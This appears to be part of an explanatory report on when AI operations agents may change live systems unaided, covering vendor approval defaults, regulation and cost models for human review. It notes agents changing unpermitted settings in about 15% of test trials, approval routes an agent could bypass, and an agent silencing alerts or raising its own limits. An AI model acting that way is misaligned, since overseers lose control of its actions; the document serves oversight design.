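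Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, and ordinary code marks its proposed repair as correct only if it exactly matches the human-verified record. If the record shows a rollback of a particular program to a particular version, an agent that proposes only "rollback" gets no credit.

This evidence comes from replays, so it can't show whether a repair would have disturbed anything else. The labels may also be less reliable than "verified" suggests. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which repair was applied, and the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion. If a tired engineer accepts a plausible but wrong suggestion, the error enters the data later used to decide what agents may do alone.

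This account comes entirely from Google. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that promotion requires sustained, statistically significant success, but they give no threshold. They report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and they show one it solved and one it got wrong. They give no error rate for the actions it took without approval.

### What commercial agents may do by default

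Companies that buy an agent often keep the vendor's defaults. Those of Microsoft, AWS and the monitoring company Datadog differ considerably.

| Agent | What it reads | What it may change | Default for changes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Azure resources within its permissions | Azure resources within its permissions, without deletions | Approval first, except in incident response plans and scheduled tasks | Administrators of the agent |
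| AWS Ops Agent | Connected accounts and tools | Operations on AWS's supported list, without deletions | Off; once on, approval every time | The operator using the agent |
| Datadog Bits AI SRE | Telemetry, linked procedures, past investigations | Nothing in production directly | Recommend only | Engineers who accept its proposed code |

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that, by default, Azure SRE Agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval. Its later documentation is less strict. A new agent starts in Review mode, where it asks first. But Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and the agent-wide mode applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. Someone who creates a response plan without changing that setting may therefore get an agent that acts without asking, although Microsoft recommends Review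 for production incidents. Microsoft is more cautious with Azure SQL Database, where automatic index creation is off by default.

Permissions can still stop an autonomous agent from making changes without approval. Microsoft explains that an agent with read-only access must ask an administrator to authorise a change, and that it then makes that one change with the administrator's credentials before going back to its own.

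In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service from Azure's command line. Other actions, such as sending an email, go ahead without approval. If the shop's database ran on Azure, the agent could change `work_mem` through Azure's command line, which would trigger an approval request. But it might also be able to make the same change with an SQL command sent through a separate connection, which might not trigger one.

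Administrators can close this gap with tool access policies, which allow a tool, block it, or make the agent ask before using it. According to Microsoft, only an administrator can create rules that block a tool or make the agent ask first, but any user can add a rule that allows a tool within one conversation. A company can also add hooks, which are checks that run before or after the agent uses a tool. Microsoft illustrates hooks with a production PostgreSQL database that keeps running out of connections. The team wants the agent to fix this alone, but with dangerous commands blocked and every action logged.

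Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve the proposals. Consistent approval is weak evidence that the agent is safe, since people tend to approve nearly everything. The period is also too short to provide many cases. A kind of incident that happens twice a week would occur eight times in four weeks. Even if all eight repairs are harmless, the true rate of harmful repairs could be as high as 31% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

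AWS has a stricter default. Its agent, called AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026, gained the ability to change resources in August 2026. In *What's new*, AWS calls the feature "directed actions", meaning operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default, and actions that create or modify resources are off.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature on a demonstration system. To turn it on, Takayama had to register a role that limits what the agent can ever do, then enable actions separately. The role AWS supplies is broad and excludes little besides identity and account management. But for each change, the agent receives temporary permission for only the operation the operator approved, and only if that operation is on AWS's supported list. The agent refuses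 to delete resources or alter the limits on its own permissions, even with approval.

In Takayama's first scenario, a missing firewall rule had cut an application off from its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but couldn't, because the operation wasn't on the list. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. Takayama had also requested the change, so no second person had to agree. AWS logs each approval under the operator's identity. Since December 2026, operators have also been able to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it, and roll changes back, according to AWS's *Document history*.

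AWS's example for tuning is a custom agent that checks slow queries and settings and writes a daily report. The agent only recommends changes.

As Tai described it at launch in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate*, Datadog's agent also leaves production changes to people. Bits AI SRE starts investigating as soon as an alert fires. If the cause is in the code, a second agent writes a fix, which engineers review before merging. Bits AI SRE's one-click actions are clerical, such as opening a ticket. Tai's post is a product announcement, so it is a weaker source than Microsoft's and AWS's documentation, and Datadog has since expanded the product.

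### Approving a class of changes in advance

An agent that acts within limits relies on an approval someone gave earlier. IT departments already work this way with changes that people make. ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, has a category called the "standard change" for low-risk, well-understood changes that the organisation has authorised in advance.

For the web shop, such a class might cover any increase in `work_mem` up to 12 megabytes, on one copy of the database at a time, with a memory check beforehand and automatic rollback afterwards. The rules the company has to follow determine whether one approval is enough for the whole class.

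### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes extensive duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure. This infrastructure covers cloud services, data centres and DNS services, so an agent at a large cloud provider could meet the infrastructure condition, but one at an ordinary web shop would not.

Even at a cloud provider, a database tuner may not be a safety component. The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example they give is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A tuner that makes queries faster does not provide this kind of protection.

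The boundary is not perfectly clear, because the definition in the Act as adopted also includes a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property. An agent that controls the temperature limits in a data centre, where a mistake could start a fire, might therefore qualify. A company that changes a general tuning agent's intended purpose by giving it a safety function can also legally become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

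Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, although it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

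A pre-approved class of changes can therefore satisfy Article 14 if the oversight works in practice. The Act requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. A stop button is of little use against an agent that can change 300 databases in a minute, so it would probably need a rate limit as well.

These duties do not apply to this category until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed them.

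### Banks and other financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the Google research programme of the same name) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It does not bind the web shop, though it probably binds the company that processes the shop's payments.

Article 9 requires a risk-based process in which a firm records, tests, assesses, approves, implements and verifies all changes to its computer systems. Management must approve the process. Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which supplements the Act with technical standards, requires a firm to document the purpose, scope and expected outcome of changes, and to plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one. Those who approve changes must also be independent of those who request and implement them.

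Neither article mentions pre-approved classes. The Act's call for a risk-based process supports them, and an independent team can assess a narrow class of changes once instead of every day. But the firm must approve "all" changes, and a class that was safe in March may include a dangerous change in November, when the database has ten times as many connections. The approach is easiest to defend if the class is narrow, software tests and records every change in it, and the team that set the bounds reviews them when conditions change.

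The independence rule is harder to satisfy. An agent that approves its own proposals would clearly have trouble meeting it, and so might an operator who asks an agent for a change and then approves it, as Takayama did. A program that enforces preset bounds could provide that independence, but only if neither the agent nor the team that runs it can edit the bounds.

In an emergency, the standards allow a firm to make a change under adequate safeguards and document, assess and approve it afterwards. This exception could cover an agent that restarts a failing payment service, but it would be hard to justify for one that enlarges a cache to save a few milliseconds.

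### US federal systems

US federal agencies select their security controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many companies use it voluntarily. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need formal control. The organisation must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, and keep a record. NIST's baseline for low-impact systems doesn't include CM-3.

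Pre-approval fits easily into this scheme. In SP 800-128, its guide to managing configurations, NIST expects organisations to identify some changes as pre-approved, and gives security patches from vendors as an example. An agency could reasonably add small memory changes to its list of pre-approved changes.

Other parts of CM-3 are harder for a tuning agent to meet. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the organisation must test and validate changes before finalising them, and NIST advises that testing should not interfere with operations. OnlineTune would have trouble meeting that condition because it searches for settings on a live database. For high-impact systems, software must also block each change until it receives the designated approvals. To use pre-approval there, an agency would have to record it in that software as a standing approval, with bounds the software can check.

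### Card payments

PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. It covers the systems that store, process or transmit this data, and others that could affect their security. The shop might be able to keep its orders database outside the standard's scope by having its payment provider handle all card details.

Requirement 6.5.1 of PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card security standard, applies to every change to an in-scope production system. The business must document the change, the reason for it, its security impact, and its approval by authorised people. It must also test that the change doesn't harm security, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if something fails.

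The requirement doesn't rule out approving a class of changes in advance, but each change still needs documentation. An assessor picks recent changes and traces each one back to its documents. If an agent makes 50 changes a day, the business needs 50 records, each linked to the approval for that class. Ordinary code can write these records, but an entry such as "agent adjusted memory" would not be enough.

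A business can also propose its own way of meeting the requirement's objective. It must then document a risk analysis, and the assessor must design tests for the method. This option could suit a program that enforces preset bounds, though it takes more work and the assessor may not be convinced.

The tests in Requirement 6.5.1 cover security, not speed or reliability. The shop could document, approve and test an increase in `work_mem` to 64 megabytes and satisfy its assessor, but its database could still run out of memory on a busy Friday.

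## Which actions should require human approval?

The rules mostly let each company decide which changes a person must approve individually. Engineers and researchers disagree about which changes should need this approval.

### Three positions

Some designs require a person to approve every change to a live system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, lets an agent read production data and draft changes freely. But a person must approve each change to production, and the agent can't delete anything there. Each approval covers one exact command and then expires. LLexus, one of the systems Zhao and colleagues audited, also leaves every change to a person.

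The best argument for this position is that no one knows much about how agents behave when they act alone. The audit found no controlled production results for language-model agents that change live systems, and in the *Incident-Arena* tests, agents changed a setting the task did not permit in about 15% of trials. A blanket rule also means the company doesn't have to sort actions into safe and dangerous ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones are hard to maintain. The main objection is that people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

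Zhao and colleagues would let agents make bounded, reversible changes without human approval, starting with frequent changes that software can test automatically. They expect an agent's authority to grow as a collection of narrow permissions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about automated security work, gives the main reason for this approach, which is that a company can tolerate errors that it can undo quickly. It also predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of an agent's changes afterwards will catch more errors than approving each one. Nobody has tested this prediction. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, similarly forecasts near-full autonomy for routine work and manual review for high-risk, complex or financial decisions, but it offers no data on safety. The weakness of this position is that even reversible changes can do lasting harm, since rollback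 doesn't bring back failed requests or lost orders.

Google treats approval mainly as a temporary stage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "short-lived" and describe it as a way for people to gain trust in the safeguards. They argue that human review can't keep up with engineering organisations that aim to produce four times as many code changes. But Google's gateway sends a request to an engineer when a safety check fails, so some approval would remain.

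Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, agrees that an agent's authority should grow with evidence, but separately for each class of action. Hundreds of clean restarts are not evidence that the same agent can safely replace the passwords that services use to reach each other. For irreversible actions that could cause widespread damage, Jarmak would always require human approval, however good the agent's record.

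That record is also easy to misread. A reviewer might approve every query an agent proposes, but only after correcting the time range in each one. The approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistake every time if it worked alone. A company should count corrections as well as approvals. Jarmak cites one proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that cutoff.

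### A test for a single change

The disagreement is largely about how often agents do harm, how often reviewers notice, and what it costs to wait. A simple test puts these together. Approval pays when:

p × c × L > R + D

Here p is the chance that the change does harm, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful change, and L is the loss if a harmful change goes ahead. R is the cost of the review and D is the cost of the delay. The average loss is p × L without review and p × (1 − c) × L with it, because harmful changes that the reviewer misses still go ahead. Review therefore reduces the average loss by p × c × L.

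*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition, without the delay, for when a person should check what software has read from a document. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for other work being kept waiting, so a task must be riskier to justify a review when the queue is longer.

In this invented example, 2% of an agent's changes do harm and a reviewer catches half of those. A review takes ten minutes and costs $20 of an engineer's time. An outage costs $100 a minute.

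| Change | Loss if harmful | Review saves | Review costs | Waiting costs | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large change to a working system | $50,000 | $500 | $20 | About $0 | Yes |
| Small change to a working system | $500 | $5 | $20 | About $0 | No |
| Large change that would end an outage | $50,000 | $500 | $20 | $1,000 | No |

The large change needs approval on an ordinary day, but during the outage it needs approval only if an engineer can answer in less than 4.8 minutes. This assumes the repair works. If it ends the outage only half the time, waiting costs $500 on average, and the decision is nearly a tie ($500 against $520). The test also doesn't count the good changes that reviewers reject. Rejecting a good repair prolongs the outage, while rejecting a good tuning change leaves the system as slow as it was.

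Much depends on how often human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) shows this for business agents in general. It kept the agent's results the same and varied only the assumed success rate of human review. Raising that rate from 80% to 85% increased the number of deployment policies that met their reliability target from 318 to 472 out of 496.

A company can measure its own catch rate by adding some known harmful proposals to the review queue, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. If engineers reject six out of 20, the catch rate is about 30%. These proposals must not be able to run, even if someone approves them.

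The catch rate also depends on how many requests reviewers see, so a company can't judge each change in isolation. Suppose an agent proposes ten large changes and 200 small ones each month. If engineers review only the large ones and catch half of the harmful ones, review saves $5,000 and costs $200. If they review all 210 and their catch rate falls to 20%, review saves $2,400 and costs $4,200, which leaves the company $1,800 worse off than if it reviewed nothing. This is the strongest case against requiring approval for every change, although the size of the fall in the catch rate is invented.

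### When the test gives no clear answer

The shop rarely knows the chance of harm. After the 300 clean trials in the earlier example, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Reviewing a $50,000 change might save nothing or up to $250, so the trials don't show whether review is worth its $20 cost.

The shop can instead work out how low the rate of harmful changes must be before review costs more than it saves. For the $50,000 change, that is 0.08%, or one harmful change in 1,250. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is lower, the shop needs about 3,750 independent trials with no harmful changes. That takes 75 days if the agent makes this kind of change 50 times a day, but more than 300 years if it makes one a month. Jarmak likewise argues that an agent may never be able to earn authority over rare, high-consequence actions from its own record. For the $500 change,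 the rate only has to be below 8%, which the shop can show with fewer than 40 such trials.

The test also fails when the shop cannot recover from the loss. An average saving is meaningful if the shop makes many such decisions and survives the bad ones. But if an agent destroys the only copy of the order history, the shop may have to close. Suppose that loss is $5 million. If the chance of it is one in 100,000, review saves an average of $25, slightly more than the $20 it costs. If the chance is one in 200,000, review saves only $12.50 and isn't worth the cost. No shop could tell these two rates apart, so it would have to guess whether to require review.

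For actions that could cause permanent loss, a fixed rule is safer than a calculation. A tested backup would help more than a reviewer, because it reduces the loss even if no one notices the mistake.

### Scoring how easily an action can be undone

Some researchers have tried to automate the choice with a score for reversibility. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that repairs failing services and calculates:

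score = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the action's estimated blast radius, and B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration. The number r measures how easily someone can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. GuardedAct acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. The researchers used 30 hand-labelled recoveries to set r at 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration, 0.45 for limiting request rates, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining servers, and 0.10 for a restart.

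The order is plausible, but a repair's score depends on the worst alternative it is compared with. Suppose draining some servers would affect 4,000 customers. If no other option would affect more, the score is 0.20 and a person must decide. If GuardedAct's options also include a repair that would affect 10,000 customers, the drain's score rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and it can go ahead without approval even though it is no safer than before. Comparing each repair with a fixed number, such as the total number of customers, would avoid this.

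### Ten kinds of action

The following table is a synthesis of the evidence and arguments so far, not a published standard. It applies to an agent with a good test record, working on a live system under normal conditions. Each default is one of the three modes of authority: act within limits, act on approval, or recommend only.

| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading telemetry | Act within limits | Reading changes nothing. The limits keep queries from overloading the system and keep customers' data out of the agent's reach. |
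| Raising a memory limit within quota | Act within limits | The quota caps the total memory, so one program cannot take what others need. If resizing requires a restart, the restart row applies. |
| Reloading a setting | Act within limits | The old value can return within seconds. The limits must cover the setting's range and exclude any setting that weakens crash protection. |
| Changing a setting that needs a restart | Act on approval | A restart disconnects users and empties the cache, and rollback needs another one. |
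| Creating an index | Act within limits for small tables; otherwise on approval | Software can test the index and remove it quickly, but building a large one can slow the database for hours. |
| Dropping an index | Act on approval | Dropping it takes a moment and rebuilding it can take hours. The agent can hide the index first, where the database allows it. |
| Cutting capacity | Act on approval | Past telemetry doesn't show next Friday's sale, and the savings can wait. |
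| Moving regional traffic | Act on approval, except under an outage plan | The move can overload the regions that receive the traffic. |
| Deleting data or environments | Recommend only | A backup may be old, incomplete or missing, and rollback cannot replace it. |
| Changing permissions, monitoring or the agent's own limits | Recommend only | Every other row depends on these safeguards. |

Sources disagree most about restarts. Jarmak's own policy approves service restarts in advance, whereas GuardedAct treats a restart as the hardest of its five actions to undo. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, classifies a restart as a change to production and requires approval if the impact is high. Whether a restart needs approval should depend on how many customers it would interrupt. If the shop has 20 web servers and one database, the agent can restart a web server alone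 because few customers would be affected, but a human should approve restarting the database, which would interrupt everyone.

They also differ on deletion. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* forbids it in production, while Jarmak's policy allows it if a person confirms each deletion. Forbidding it is better for a tuning agent, which rarely needs to delete data to make a system faster. Even with the best display in the earlier experiment, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. If data must be deleted, a person who has checked the backup can do it with separate credentials.

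The last row is the least controversial. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that only people should decide to change an agent's limits or disable a control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that operators must be able to pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls they use to do this. If the shop's agent could raise its own ceiling for `work_mem` from 12 to 64 megabytes, the ceiling would provide no protection. The agent could also hide harm from its other changes if it could silence an alert.

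### What moves an action to another row

Peak load can make an ordinary action dangerous. Suppose a company has three regions of equal capacity, each running at 50%. If an agent moves all traffic out of one, the other two rise to 75%. At the evening peak, when each region is at 80%, the same move would need 120% of the other two regions' capacity. An agent that may move traffic without approval on a quiet morning should therefore need approval at the evening peak, or the program that carries out the move should block it.

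Delaying a repair does more harm during an open incident, which is a reason to let the agent carry out one that engineers approved beforehand. But the agent should stop tuning until the incident is over. If it changes a cache size while engineers are investigating slow payments, they can't tell whether the next drop in latency came from their repair or from the cache change.

The agent should also wait when another change is already in progress. If an engineer is raising the shop's connection limit, for example, the agent should let that change finish and repeat its memory check before raising `work_mem`.

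Whether a change needs approval should also depend on the agent's recent results. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a circuit breaker stops the agent and calls a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the reading that prompted it. If a diagnosis depends on log text that outsiders can write, a person should also check it before the agent makes a consequential change.

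Engineers' workload is harder to account for. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes a gate that adjusts when to request human help based on how busy the on-call engineers are, how important the service is, and how certain the diagnosis is. Busy engineers review badly, so it makes sense to send them fewer requests, but the agent should postpone risky tuning changes rather than make them without review. The paper's design also lets an agent gather more evidence or do nothing.

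Ordinary code should apply these adjustments, since an agent proposing a change is a poor judge of whether conditions allow it. The code can tighten the rules automatically, but a person should decide when to loosen them. For an outage plan, a person can make that decision months before an outage, when engineers have time to test how much traffic each region can handle.

### Approving a policy instead of each change

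A small change may not justify its own review, but a thousand of them justify an engineer's attention as a group. If each has a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss, together they would cost the shop $10,000 on average, while reviewing each one would cost $20,000. Suppose an engineer instead spends two hours, or $240, writing limits for the whole class, and this halves the rate of harm. The shop avoids $5,000 in losses, and nobody has to answer a thousand requests. These figures are invented too, and the saving depends on how good the limits are. A mistake in the limits could affect every change they cover, so a second engineer should review them carefully.

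*A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes an order for applying such a policy. Software first checks the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and sends everything else to a person. The shop's policy might forbid weakening crash protection and allow increases in `work_mem` up to 12 megabytes on one copy of the database at a time. If the agent asks to do both in one request, the software refuses it because it checks the forbidden actions first.

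The limits should apply to the setting's final value as well as to the size of each step. If a rule lets the agent raise `work_mem` by up to 25% at a time, ten increases can take it from 4 to about 37 megabytes. At that value, 200 large sorts would need about 7.3 gigabytes. With the 2 gigabytes of shared buffers, the total would be about 9.3, more than the server's 8. A ceiling of 12 megabytes on `work_mem` prevents this however many steps the agent takes.

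Before the policy takes effect, the team can apply it to the past three months of changes and list the ones the agent could have made without approval. If the list includes a change that caused an outage, the policy is too loose. This check can only reveal problems that have already occurred, so the policy also needs an expiry date and an owner who reviews it when the number of connections, the hardware or the model changes.

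After that, engineers can check a random sample of the agent's changes. If 20 out of 1,000 changes were harmful, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. The engineers would still have to recognise it as harmful, and the harm would already have happened, so sampling suits changes the shop can undo. They should also investigate every change that is rolled back, since those are more likely to reveal a flaw in the policy.

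The software must enforce the policy. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, but an audit later found that some scripts skipped the queue when a required component was missing. The shop can check for the same fault by disabling the program that checks the policy on a test copy and submitting a change. If the change goes through, the agent has more authority than intended.
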